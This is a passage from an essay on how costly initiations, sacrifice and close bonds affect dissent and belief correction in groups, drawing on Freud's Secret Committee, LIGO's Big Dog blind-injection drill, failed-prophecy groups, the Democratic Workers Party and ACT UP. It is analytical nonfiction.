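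Dropout figures are a poor measure of selection in any case. A recruit may quit because he doesn't care about the fraternity, or because he is injured, short of money or unwilling to put up with abuse. The figures also leave out anyone who didn't apply because of the fraternity's reputation.

It's also not clear that hazers are trying to make newcomers give something up. Cimino and Thomas suspect that hazers plan ordeals by how unpleasant each will feel. A fraternity that only wanted newcomers to give something up could ask for donations, or have them spend their energy on dancing or sport. Being mocked while undressed is horrible but takes little time or money. Cimino and Thomas surveyed 275 members of three fraternities and found mixed support for their idea. They think this is partly because some members gave the answers that sounded best.

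If the filter works through discomfort, it may keep people who tolerate humiliation and lose people who won't take orders from a stranger, some of whom might have been good critics. People in research communities more often sacrifice money or time, which probably favors different people, such as those with savings or without children.

### Sincerity and truth

Sacrifice can change what people believe as well as who is in the group. In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich described credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that would be costly for someone who didn't believe what they were saying. People learn much of what they know from others, who may be lying, so it makes sense to check whether speakers act on their words. If a woman says that an unfamiliar mushroom is safe and then eats one, onlookers have good reason to think she means it.

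Sacrifices can be strong evidence of sincerity. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker believes her own warning. If 40% of sincere people would make a certain sacrifice but only 5% of insincere people would, seeing her make that sacrifice should raise the observer's estimate to 89%.

A sacrifice is much stronger evidence that a person sincerely believes a claim than that the claim is true. Suppose that well-informed people who look into a claim come to believe it 60% of the time if it is true and 40% if it is false. An observer who gave the claim a 30% chance of being true should raise that only to about 39% after learning for certain that one such person believes it. A bigger sacrifice can't add much, because the observer is already sure that the person is sincere.

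Ten believers who had each reached their view independently would raise the observer's estimate from 30% to about 96%. But if the same book had persuaded all ten, they would count for little more than one. Selection also weakens the evidence. If another ten people had examined the claim just as carefully, found it unconvincing and not joined, the two groups would cancel out exactly and the estimate should stay at 30%, but an observer who met only those who joined wouldn't know about the others.

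Sacrifices are some reason to trust the people who make them, because someone about to give up half her salary has a strong reason to check the argument first. But afterwards, she has a reason not to find a mistake in it. Eating a mushroom to show that it's safe is a special case, because it tests the claim as well as the speaker's sincerity, and everyone will see whether she falls ill. Giving up a career or going on hunger strike because AI might cause a catastrophe doesn't test whether it will.

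The same reasoning applies to people who leave. If a researcher gives up her job and most of her friends because she no longer believes in the danger, her sacrifice is as good a sign of sincerity as those of the people who stay. A group that is moved by its members' sacrifices but dismisses hers isn't weighing the evidence fairly.

### When leaving is expensive

Hirschman called leaving "exit" and speaking up "voice". He noticed that when exit is easy, the people who care most about quality may leave first, and the group then loses its best-informed complaints. Having a lot to lose by leaving, like loyalty, can keep these people in the group long enough to complain. But if the group can expel its critics, they risk the same loss by speaking up.

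A made-up example shows how the same cost can have opposite effects. A member thinks her group is making a serious mistake. Staying and saying nothing is worth 0 to her, and having the group fix the mistake would be worth 10. Life outside the group would be worth 4, minus whatever she loses by leaving. If she speaks up, there is a 30% chance that the group listens, a 20% chance that it expels her and a 50% chance that nothing happens.

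| Cost of leaving | Score if she leaves | Score if she speaks up | Score if she stays silent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.8 | 0 | Leave |
| 5 | −1 | 2.8 | 0 | Speak up |
| 20 | −16 | −0.2 | 0 | Stay silent |

If she would lose nothing by leaving, she leaves. If she would lose a moderate amount, she stays and criticizes. If she would lose a great deal, she stays silent, because even a one-in-five chance of expulsion is too frightening. If the group could credibly promise never to expel or shun anyone for criticism, speaking up would be better for her than silence, however much she would lose by leaving. Members therefore stay silent when they would lose a lot by leaving and criticism is risky. Someone whose job, housemates and visa all depend on one small community would be in the bottom row of the table unless she was confident that criticism was safe.

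Members face another disadvantage when leaving is hard. Leaders may listen to a complaint partly because they fear losing the person who makes it. If they know that she would lose too much by leaving, they can ignore her. The example leaves this out because it assumes that the chance of being heard stays at 30%.

Hirschman expected people who had gone through a severe initiation to be slow to admit that anything was wrong, but then to fight harder than others to fix it. He designed an experiment with the psychologists Philip Zimbardo and Mark Snyder to test this. If he was right, the laboratory studies, which measure dissent soon after an ordeal, could find conformity in people who would later become the most determined critics.

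### Evaporative cooling

Some cults seem to believe more strongly after a prophecy fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and was one of the first people to work on AI risk, suggested in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) that this might happen because the moderates have left. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people who have given away their possessions can't bear to admit they were wrong.

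He took the name from a technique physicists use to cool a cloud of atoms in a trap that only the fastest can escape. Each atom that escapes takes more than its share of the energy, so those left behind are colder on average, even if none of them slows down. In a group, the people most likely to leave after a failed prophecy are the relatively sceptical ones, who had been restraining the others.

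Suppose a group has 80 believers and 20 doubters. It goes through three crises, and each time 5% of the believers and 30% of the doubters leave.

| | Believers | Doubters | Doubters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After one round | 76 | 14 | 15.6% |
| After two rounds | 72.2 | 9.8 | 12.0% |
| After three rounds | 68.6 | 6.9 | 9.1% |

If believers think the core claim is 90% likely and doubters think it is 40% likely, the group's average confidence rises from 80% to about 85%, though no individual has become more confident. The change is more noticeable in small meetings, where the chance that eight randomly chosen members include at least one doubter drops from about 84% to about 55%.

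The group might easily miss what was happening. Of the roughly 25 people who left, 11 were believers, so the departures wouldn't look like a walkout by doubters. Each person who stayed could also truthfully say that nobody had pressured them.

Dissonance should make the people who stay more certain, while evaporative cooling should leave their beliefs unchanged if it works only by selection. A survey that followed the same people through a crisis could distinguish the two. Yudkowsky thinks that cooling can also change individuals' beliefs, because those who remain hear fewer moderate voices and encourage one another.

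His evidence is two anecdotes, and nobody measured beliefs before and after in either case. He describes a mailing list on which a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them left, which moved the list to the left. He also suggests that the novelist Ayn Rand's most devoted followers stayed with her after a scandal split her movement. A reader from the rival camp disagreed, saying that the two sides understood her philosophy differently and that neither had fanatics.

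Yudkowsky advised groups not to eject anyone until well after it seems justified. Once a group has removed its most extreme dissenter, someone more moderate becomes the odd one out. But he also thought that an online discussion has to exclude trolls, and that a technical mailing list may even have to exclude pleasant people who don't know the subject.

New recruits slow the cooling but may not stop it. If the group in the example replaced everyone who left, and 20% of the recruits were doubters, doubters would fall to about 11% of the group after three rounds and to 4% in the long run. Entry costs that put doubters off would lower that share further. It would rise if some believers changed their minds and stayed in the group.

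## How have close scientific groups handled doubts about their claims?

A research group that has lost its doubters can still find out that it is wrong if its experimental results keep contradicting its claims, but this is much easier for some groups than for others. Sigmund Freud's closest followers had no agreed test for their theories and relied largely on one another's judgement. By contrast, physicists searching for gravitational waves once planted a fake signal in their own data to see how their colleagues would interpret it.

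### Freud's Secret Committee

By the summer of 1912, Alfred Adler had left Freud's circle after a bitter dispute, and Freud's relations with Wilhelm Stekel and Carl Jung were close to collapse. The Welsh psychoanalyst Ernest Jones proposed that a few trusted men form a secret group to protect Freud and his work. Its first members were Jones, Karl Abraham, Sándor Ferenczi, Otto Rank and Hanns Sachs, and Max Eitingon joined in 1919. Freud gave the members ancient engraved stones, which they wore in gold rings.

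The Committee's members had rings, and they also had power in the movement. According to The New York Review of Books, Freud let them appoint the editors of its journals and the officials of its organisations in various countries. A member who fell out with the others could therefore lose influence in the movement as well as their friendship.

Members also promised that anyone who wanted to depart from a basic doctrine, such as repression, the unconscious or infantile sexuality, would discuss his views with the others before doing so publicly. Jones (1955), in *The Life and Work of Sigmund Freud*, describes this as their only definite obligation. The promise allowed dissent, and a private discussion might have improved a criticism by exposing its weak points. But it also gave the group a chance to change the critic's mind before anyone outside heard his objection.

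Jones published this account more than forty years after the event, when the other five men were dead, but the letters of 1912 support his general picture. Jones told Freud that he wanted a "ring round you of men who will deal with the opposition". In another letter, quoted in a French-language critique hosted by UCLouvain, he compared the members to Charlemagne's paladins, guarding their master's kingdom and policy. Freud replied warmly to the original proposal and wanted the group to defend the cause after his death. The public did not know about the Committee until Sachs described it in a 1944 memoir. No Subject's *Secret Committee* advises caution about the memoir because Sachs regarded Freud as a hero.

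The members' later circular letters are less romantic. Psychoanalytic Electronic Publishing (2025) describes them as mostly business correspondence about congresses, translations, money and journals. The letters still show rivalry, because each man had some hope of becoming Freud's successor.

The promise faced its main test at the end of 1923, when Rank published a book that traced anxiety back to the shock of birth, and he and Ferenczi published another on psychoanalytic technique. Jones's biography presents this as a breach of the promise because the two men had not discussed the books with the rest of the Committee. Freud was more relaxed at the time. In a circular letter of February 1924, he told the members that half a dozen men of different temperaments couldn't agree on every question, and that full agreement wasn't even desirable, so long as nobody abandoned the common premises of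 psychoanalysis.

Abraham was more alarmed and warned Freud that the movement was in danger. By April the Committee had dissolved. In December, Rank apologised to his colleagues in a letter and blamed his behaviour on a neurosis that Freud's cancer had set off. They forgave him, but when they revived the Committee, Freud's daughter Anna took Rank's place. He broke with Freud for good in 1926.

Rank's apology shows how a group like this could settle a dispute without examining the disputed claim. He described his own dissent as a symptom, and his colleagues accepted the diagnosis. Psychoanalysts explained beliefs by their hidden motives, so they could explain any critic's objection this way, whether or not the objection was correct.

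Ferenczi's most serious break with Freud came in 1932, several years after the Committee had given up its secrecy and become a more ordinary board of officials. He had come to believe that many of his patients really had been sexually abused as children, and that a cold, authoritarian analyst repeated the harm. Freud urged him not to publish his paper on this, but Ferenczi presented it at a congress anyway, and it came out in German in 1933. After Ferenczi died that May, Jones dropped the planned English translation, and the paper did not appear in English until 1949.

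Jones and other witnesses disagree most sharply about Ferenczi's last years. In the final volume of his biography of Freud (1957), Jones wrote that Ferenczi had become mentally ill, which made Ferenczi's late ideas easy to dismiss. Michael Balint, a former pupil who saw Ferenczi in his last months, replied that Ferenczi had been physically ill but lucid. Jones had been a party to these quarrels, so his word alone is poor evidence of Ferenczi's mental state.

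Freud's circle resisted both Ferenczi and Rank. Later clinicians have largely agreed with Ferenczi that sexual abuse of children is real and common, while Rank's theory of birth has won few followers. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the circle's resistance was a poor guide to whether a criticism was sound.

It's much less clear that the bond was to blame. Nobody measured identity fusion, and there was no comparison group of analysts without rings. Adler had left before the Committee existed, so its ceremonies can't have caused the intolerance that drove him out. Rank and Ferenczi, who both wore the ring, later published their disagreements. Members also depended on Freud for their professional standing, and those competing to succeed him had a motive to find fault with one another.

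The critique hosted by UCLouvain offers another explanation. Psychoanalysts had no objective criteria for judging an interpretation, so they relied on the master's authority and the opinions of his loyal followers. If so, men who barely knew one another might have behaved in much the same way, because they too would have had no experiment to appeal to.

### The Big Dog

Physicists looking for gravitational waves have experiments, but the results can be very hard to interpret. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space predicted by Einstein's theory of general relativity. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, each with two 4-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by less than the width of a proton. Other disturbances can move the mirrors in the arms, and the physicists can't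 always tell what caused a blip in the data.

In 2009, LIGO and its European partner Virgo agreed to let a team of about five people fake a discovery. Two participants, Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, describe the exercise in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. The team could insert simulated signals, known as blind injections, by nudging the detectors' mirrors with a magnetic field, without telling their colleagues. The number of injections could be zero, so analysts who found nothing couldn't conclude that they had missed something. The team left traces of its work in data channels that everyone else promised not to look at.

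On 16 September 2010, the detectors picked up the rising "chirp" that physicists expect when two very dense objects, such as black holes, spiral together. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed it by phone for half an hour, then pointed telescopes at the part of the sky it seemed to come from. The signal was nicknamed "Big Dog" because that area was near the constellation Canis Major. For the next six months, the collaboration had to work as if the signal was real while knowing it might not be.

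The analysts needed to know how often noise alone would produce something similar. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011), they shifted one detector's record in time against the other's by multiples of five seconds. A real wave reaches both sites within about a hundredth of a second, so it can't match itself after such a shift, and the remaining matches should be accidents. Trying every possible shift on four months of data gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation. Five accidental matches were at least as strong as the Big Dog, or one every 40,000 years. But a false alarm could have turned up in any of the search's six categories, so the analysts divided by six and arrived at about one every 7,000 years.

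This number was open to argument because all five accidental matches paired the Big Dog itself, as the Washington detector had recorded it, with unrelated noise in Louisiana. The physicists called these matches "little dogs". If the Big Dog was a real wave, the little dogs did not belong in an estimate of the noise, and all five disappeared when the analysts cut out eight seconds of data around the signal. But removing them meant assuming that the signal was real, which was what the analysts were trying to determine. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, says that leaving them in seems crazy, that removing them is a dangerous bias, and that he knows of no right answer. The figure of 7,000 years comes from leaving them in, which was the more cautious choice.

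The LIGO Scientific Collaboration drafted a paper announcing the discovery of gravitational waves, and a separate detection committee checked the work. On 14 March 2011, some 300 members met in Arcadia, California, and another 100 joined by video. The collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* reports that they voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. After they opened the champagne, Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, opened an envelope he had carried for months and told them that the signal was a fake, planted to test the search.

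The drill exposed some mistakes, mainly by the people who had set it. They had used old software with two bugs. One made a collision between a neutron star and a black hole look like one between two black holes, and the other made the signal appear to come from the wrong part of the sky. Once the analysts allowed for the bugs, they recovered the right values. After they removed the fake signal from the data, no convincing candidates remained.

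An earlier round of the exercise went less smoothly. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that one fake signal fell in a period of ground vibration in Louisiana, and an automatic quality check rejected it. The analysts planned to search the rejected periods later, but someone revealed the answers before they could, so that part of the test never took place.

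### What the drill tested

In the 2010 drill, the collaboration could have failed by missing the signal, explaining it away or arguing about it without reaching a decision. The drill couldn't show whether members would reject a false alarm, because the injectors had designed the signal to look like a real gravitational wave. The members voted unanimously to announce an event that had never happened, although they knew the signal might be an injection and the envelope prevented them from publishing the claim. Testing how well the group resists false discoveries would require something that only resembles a gravitational wave, such as an unusual detector fault.

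The exercise also didn't test the core claim that gravitational waves exist, only whether the physicists could detect one. The injectors had calculated the fake signal from the theory that predicts the waves, so finding it was not evidence for or against that theory. Weinstein points out that if the theory were wrong and there were no waves, every candidate would be noise, however unlikely the noise looked. The physicists' confidence that the waves exist came from other evidence, mainly observations of two neutron stars that were losing energy at the rate Einstein's theory predicts.

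A drill like this requires someone to have the right answer, as Marx did. Nobody has the answer to whether a group's most basic belief is true, so the method is much better suited to checking the group's procedures than to checking that belief.

The possibility of a fake signal changed how people approached the evidence. Kanner and Weinstein say that some members were inclined to dismiss any signal because they thought the detectors weren't sensitive enough, while others badly wanted a discovery. A possible injection gave both groups a reason to doubt themselves, since sceptics had to consider that the signal might be good enough to pass every test, and enthusiasts that it might be a trick. Doubting the signal was part of the exercise, so doubters had less need to prove their loyalty. The point about loyalty is an inference from how the drill worked, since nobody asked members whether it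 made them feel safer to disagree.

### What Harry Collins saw

The sociologist Harry Collins has studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972 and had access to their internal discussions. *Gravity's Ghost* (Collins, 2011) describes 18 months of argument over an earlier candidate, the "Equinox Event" of 2007, which also turned out to be a blind injection. His expanded book, *Gravity's Ghost and Big Dog* (University of Chicago Press), covers the Big Dog. Science News describes the debates in it as occasionally heated, and the book's table of contents lists chapters on the little dogs, on the choice between "discovery" and "evidence", and on "Twenty-Five Philosophical Decisions".

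Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, argues that the data alone couldn't settle the matter. The analysis depended on many assumptions and customary procedures that nobody could prove by calculation or logic, so the physicists also had to reach a social agreement about what the data meant, though this doesn't imply that they made the answer up. In the decision about the little dogs, for example, two competent people could do all the sums correctly and still disagree.

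Participants give a similar account. Some members wanted to claim only "evidence", some wanted to wait until they had seen more events, and others thought the draft was too timid. The roughly 700 people involved argued over every word. The title they settled on began "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves", and Kanner and Weinstein remark that you can almost hear the compromise in it. The unanimous vote at Arcadia came after months of open disagreement, so anyone who saw only the vote would have got the wrong impression of the group.

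The physicists had also argued fiercely before any blind injections on this scale. In 2003 a strict, pre-planned search produced one candidate, which soon turned out to be the noise of a lost propeller plane flying over the Washington site. Everyone could hear the plane on the microphones, but the group had committed to rules meant to stop people from discarding awkward results after seeing them. Weinstein recalls a long "religious war" over whether to count the plane in the final statistics, between statistical purists and many of the people who had built the detectors.

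When a real signal arrived in September 2015, members reused the checklist and committee structure from the Big Dog. They also refused to take a colleague's word that it wasn't another test, and searched dozens of data channels for signs that someone, such as a disgruntled former employee, had injected it. Kanner and Weinstein remember the mood as surprisingly calm and credit much of that to the drill. Some members still wanted to wait for a second event before claiming anything. Members also disagreed about whether to call the detection "direct", and the people writing the paper settled the matter by polling the whole collaboration (Elder 2023, *On the “Direct Detection” of Gravitational Waves*).

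This makes LIGO a good example of a group that shared a demanding experience and went on arguing, but it isn't evidence that the experience made members more willing to argue. Nobody measured fusion or asked whether members felt closer after six months of hard work and a fake celebration. Members may have argued for other reasons. About half a dozen earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had ended in fierce disputes and failure, so they had good reason to fear another. They also had two detectors to compare, a separate committee to satisfy and other scientists ready to ridicule them if they were wrong. *Gravitational Waves* (2012) calls the time and effort the drill took "extreme".

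### When a leading scientist dies

Freud's circle and LIGO are single groups, so it's impossible to know how either would have behaved if its members had been less close. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) took a statistical approach in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth gains acceptance mainly because its opponents eventually die.

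The three economists began with nearly 13,000 elite American life scientists, 452 of whom had died while still active in research. They took important papers by each of these scientists and found others on the same narrow topic using the related-articles tool in PubMed, a database of medical research. They treated each cluster of related papers as a subfield. They then matched these subfields with similar ones in which a comparable scientist had lived on, and compared how many papers appeared each year before and after the death.

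The matching is important because topics go in and out of fashion anyway, so a drop in papers after a death isn't good evidence of an effect if similar topics declined at the same time. A scientist's early death is also unlikely to depend on whether her subfield was about to take off. Early deaths therefore provide much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of fields with strong and weak leaders.

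After a star scientist died, former collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never written a paper with the star published about 8% more. The increase can outweigh the decline because non-collaborators write most of the papers. The additional papers came mainly from newcomers rather than from the star's established competitors. These papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

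These findings suggest that something about a living star keeps outsiders away, perhaps her intellectual authority, her control over money and publication, or the closeness of the people around her. Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by comparing the fields that outsiders entered after a star's death with those they didn't.

Direct control by the star seems the least likely explanation, because few of the dead scientists had been editing journals or sitting on the panels that review government grant applications. The star's authority is a better explanation, because outsiders moved in most where the star had been especially important to the subfield, as one would expect if they had been reluctant to challenge her. They might have feared a hostile reception or thought that she had already solved the best problems, and publication counts can't distinguish between these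 reasons.

Fewer outsiders entered when the star's surviving collaborators held influential positions at journals or on grant panels, so control of resources may matter after all, through the collaborators instead of the star. Fewer also entered when the star's co-authors had often written papers with one another, and when the subfield's papers were closely related in their ideas. The co-author result is the study's best hint that close relationships can shut people out.

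It's only a hint, because scientists who write papers together may be devoted to one another, but they may also share a laboratory, need the same expensive equipment or happen to agree. Azoulay and colleagues didn't measure fusion or any other feeling of attachment, and their data don't show whether the co-authors had been through an ordeal together. The closeness of a network also isn't close to random, as the timing of a death is, so tight-knit subfields may be harder for newcomers to enter because the work requires years of specialised training.

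It is also unclear why collaborators' output fell. They may have lost a source of ideas, funding or motivation, or taken the chance to work on something else. An earlier study by Azoulay and other colleagues found that after a star scientist died, co-authors' overall output, adjusted for quality, fell by only 5% to 8%. The larger drop within the subfield may therefore mean many of them changed topics.

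The study bears most directly on the third link in the chain from bonding to false beliefs. It shows that a field can miss out on ideas because the people who have them stay out of it, which would happen even if every insider spoke freely. It doesn't show whether members of a star's circle kept their doubts to themselves, or whether the newcomers' ideas corrected any errors. The newcomers' highly cited papers show that other scientists found the new directions useful, but the dead star's claims may have been true, and the newcomers may have been asking different questions.

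## What happened in committed movements when central beliefs were challenged?

Members of religious and political movements often give up more for a belief than scientists do, and they can rarely test it with an instrument. Three American groups whose central beliefs were challenged responded very differently. A small circle that expected flying saucers in 1954 seems to have dropped its prophecy fairly quickly, although psychologists made it famous for holding on to it. A Marxist party in San Francisco obeyed its leader for eleven years, then removed her in about two weeks. The AIDS campaign ACT UP changed its position on medical trials while many of its members were dying, and some of the people who had led the change then left.

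### The flood that didn't come

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue believers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian. The university dismissed him that December for promoting the prophecy too aggressively. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers, to see what would happen if the flood didn't come.

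The three psychologists predicted that people who had invested heavily in a belief, and who had other believers to support them, would keep it even after events proved it false. They would also try harder to convert others, because each convert would reassure them. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that this happened. The saucers failed to arrive at several appointed times, and early on 21 December Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press themselves. The book said that Martin and the Laugheads kept their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting". Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance a year later, and scholars have since used the case to explain how other religions survived, including early Christianity.

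Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this story against UFO magazines of the time and Festinger's own papers, including a newly unsealed box. He concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that the psychologists knew it.

His case is strongest on recruitment. The book's argument depends on the group keeping quiet before the flood date and speaking out afterwards, but as early as April, Martin's alien messages had told her to spread the news. In August, Charles Laughead sent a letter about the flood to more than fifty recipients. The book says none of them printed it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* did. The psychologists also treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book treats this as part of the quiet period. On 18 December,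 after the aliens had missed a first appointment, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book cites this as an example of the group's efforts to convert people.

If members had been recruiting all along, their calls to the press are weak evidence that their behavior changed. Kelly suggests that they had been too busy to talk to reporters who mocked them. They were rehearsing a password ("I left my hat at home") and removing all the metal from their clothes for the journey.

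The evidence about what members believed afterwards is more mixed. Kelly concedes that they acted on the new message for several days, and according to the book, at least one follower was still asking Martin for messages in January. But an observer who arrived on Christmas Day found no leadership and no recruiting, and the group soon scattered. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, which Kelly calls a recantation. Charles Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead, which sounds to me more like a believer reinterpreting a failed prediction to rescue it. Kelly found no record of either Laughead formally recanting, and in May 1955 they waited for another saucer on the word of a different psychic.

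Martin taught for decades afterward under the name Sister Thedra. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of teachings, none of which defends the flood prophecy or the message that explained it away. This is good evidence that she stopped promoting them, though it doesn't show what she privately believed. She and Laughead also had a practical reason to tone down their claims. She had left Chicago under threat of commitment to a mental hospital, and Michigan authorities were investigating his sanity. The psychologists blamed these legal troubles for the group's end, while Kelly blames the failed prophecy, and both probably contributed.

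All three went on believing in aliens and psychic messages, as they had before they met. Kelly reasonably doesn't count this as belief surviving disproof, because the book's claim was about Martin's specific prophecy. But the believers gave up a dated prediction and kept the more basic belief that aliens were sending messages, which a failed prediction could not refute. A group can correct an error of detail quite quickly without changing its core claim.

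### Brother Henry

The psychologists also did much to produce what they observed. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was the favourite son of God. Riecken wrote in his notes that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it any sort of message. When the saucers failed to come, he ridiculed Martin's first attempt to explain why and walked out of the house. Laughead followed, and Riecken said his own faith was weakening and begged for help.

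Laughead's reply seems to express dissonance theory perfectly. He said that he had "given up just about everything" and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened, began writing and produced the message about the cancelled flood. Laughead may well have meant what he said, since he had lost his job. But he said it to comfort Riecken, whom the group thought holy, so nobody can know whether he would have said it unprompted.

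The paid observers also influenced the group. One of them, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation of her prophecy. Williams also pretended to channel messages from space for another follower. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams told her to stop investigating. After the predicted date of the flood, Riecken claimed to be the "earthly verifier" of the aliens' records so that members would give him interviews.

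The group was less united than its reputation suggests. *When Prophecy Fails* reports that only 8 of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan were heavily committed, and that several followers drifted away as the aliens repeatedly failed to arrive when expected. Yet a year after the book came out, Festinger wrote that the group's 25 to 30 members "believed completely".

Some readers think Kelly overstates his case, though they don't refute his findings. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reported those findings in detail, and SocraticGadfly (2025), in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*, quotes its judgement that he exposed many ethical breaches but hasn't convinced everyone that the older ideas are wrong. In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter suspected him of exaggerating the gap between the book and reality, but admitted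 to having read neither the book nor the archive. Dissonance theory also rests on many experiments, which have their own problems, so it doesn't depend only on the study of Martin's group.

### Other failed prophecies

Later studies mostly didn't find the burst of recruiting that Festinger expected after a failed prophecy. Researchers who studied a group of Pentecostals in 1962 found none. A Baha'i group that wrongly predicted an apocalypse lost members, conviction and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who have expected the end of the world more than once, found that failed predictions harmed their recruiting.

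It is harder to say whether groups survive a failed prophecy. Two influential reviews concluded that they usually do. Kelly (2025) disputes this in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, and his paper on Martin's group summarises the reasons. Of the five groups that the earlier review counted as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost a great many members and one left too little evidence to tell. Groups that still exist are also easier to study. If only 10 of 100 groups survive failed prophecies, and scholars hear about 9 of the survivors but only 9 of the 90 that collapsed, half the groups they hear about will be survivors, although the true rate is 10%.

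The survival of the Jehovah's Witnesses suggests how a core claim can outlive the predictions based on it. In *How Prophecy Succeeds*, Chryssides (2010) traces how the organisation changed its calculations about the last days over four periods, and argues that it doesn't regard prophecy as a prediction that can fail. Believers who share this view can treat a wrong date as a calculation error.

### The Democratic Workers Party

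Unlike Martin's followers, who were waiting for a specific date, the Democratic Workers Party was preparing for a revolution whose timing nobody could predict. Thirteen women founded the party in San Francisco in 1974, and Marlene Dixon, a Marxist professor, soon became its leader. The founders wanted a disciplined party that would lead the American working class to socialism while taking feminism seriously. The party claimed about 500 members at its height, but its full-time core never exceeded 125.

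A woman who spent ten years in the party, mostly in leading positions, later described its routine. Full-time members worked from nine in the morning until eleven at night, usually seven days a week, and members with outside jobs came straight from work. Everyone wrote weekly reports on their own mistakes and others' security breaches. By 1985 members kept about $650 a month and gave the party everything else they earned. Most lived with other members, and many lost touch with family and friends because they had no time to see them and couldn't tell them what they were doing.

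Members also criticised one another constantly. At a typical session, a leader denounced somebody, and then each person in the room had to agree and preferably add a new fault. Anyone who stayed silent or sounded half-hearted could become the next target. Members could ask questions only after expressing agreement. They criticised each other's attitudes but never the leader or her doctrines, so the party had almost no dissent despite all the criticism.

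The party punished open doubt severely. In 1975 Dixon drove out her main rival among the founders after assigning the woman's best friend to investigate her. Members had to pretend not to see her if they passed her in the street, and a squad of her former comrades ransacked her home. Dixon eventually expelled eight of the other twelve founders. After the mass deaths at Jonestown in 1978, a member of the party's central committee asked whether the party might be a cult too. Dixon answered that it couldn't be, because its members submitted to transformation willingly, and the party added her answer to its training.

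### Why correction came all at once

By 1985 Dixon was drinking heavily, according to former members, and talked of abandoning most of the party to start a think tank in Washington. She had also turned on her deputy, who began quietly encouraging others to criticise her. An official campaign on "quality of life" unexpectedly gave members a chance to speak up. In meetings meant to stay within safe limits, people talked about their loneliness, and one exhausted doctor said he prayed every day for a heart attack. After Dixon left for Eastern Europe, the leading members told one another what they knew about her. They then called in everyone else, including some people the party had expelled, and talked for two weeks. In late October about a hundred members voted unanimously to expel Dixon and dissolve the party.

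The people who had kept quiet already knew many of the facts. Middle-ranking leaders knew that Dixon was often incoherent and saw it as their duty to hide this from the rank and file. Ordinary members knew they were miserable, but the rules against discussing party life made it hard to find out that others were too, so each person could think the fault was their own.

A simple model shows why such silence can end suddenly. Suppose all 100 members of a party want change, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. One is willing to speak first, another needs one person to have spoken, another needs two, and so on up to 99. Once the first member speaks, everyone follows. If the party expels that member beforehand, the other 99 stay silent, although they are just as unhappy. Dixon's purges removed the people most likely to speak first, and the discussions about quality of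 life made it possible for someone else to do so.

It's less clear that the party corrected its core claim. Elbaum (1987), in *On the DWP's Demise*, confirms the unanimous vote and describes the party's internal life as cult-like. He says the trigger was the first open discussion of that life, not a review of the party's politics, and that former members then agreed on virtually nothing else. One circle of them wrote a history that seemed to blame the whole idea of a Leninist party, while others kept working together in a research group. Elbaum, himself a Leninist, concluded that Dixon's party had misunderstood Leninism. He may have been right, but a believer can say the same about any failed party, and so never treat a failure as evidence against Leninism.

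The unanimity of the last vote is also a little suspicious. Members had spent a decade learning to agree with the group, and anyone who still admired Dixon may have found it hard to say so that week.

### ACT UP and the placebo

ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, began in New York in 1987. Its members nursed dying friends, went to jail together after protests and turned some funerals into demonstrations. These shared ordeals were severe, and members had good reason to be impatient with anyone who told them to wait.

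At first, AIDS activists mainly demanded access to experimental drugs, under the slogan "Drugs Into Bodies." Many thought it cruel to give a dying person a placebo, and they also objected to the strict rules about who could join a trial. Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist who was going blind from an infection. Researchers refused him a drug that might have helped because he had already tried another one. His roommate was putting off treatment to remain a "pure subject" for a better trial later.

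The activists largely won. *How ACT UP Changed America* (2021) recounts that by 1990 the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had accepted a "parallel track" that gave patients promising drugs before trials had shown that they worked. Activists also demanded a say in the trials. Mark Harrington, one of ACT UP's treatment specialists, recalls that he and his colleagues got a cold welcome at their first meeting of the federal AIDS trials network in November 1989. After months of struggle, activists and people with HIV had votes on each of the network's committees.

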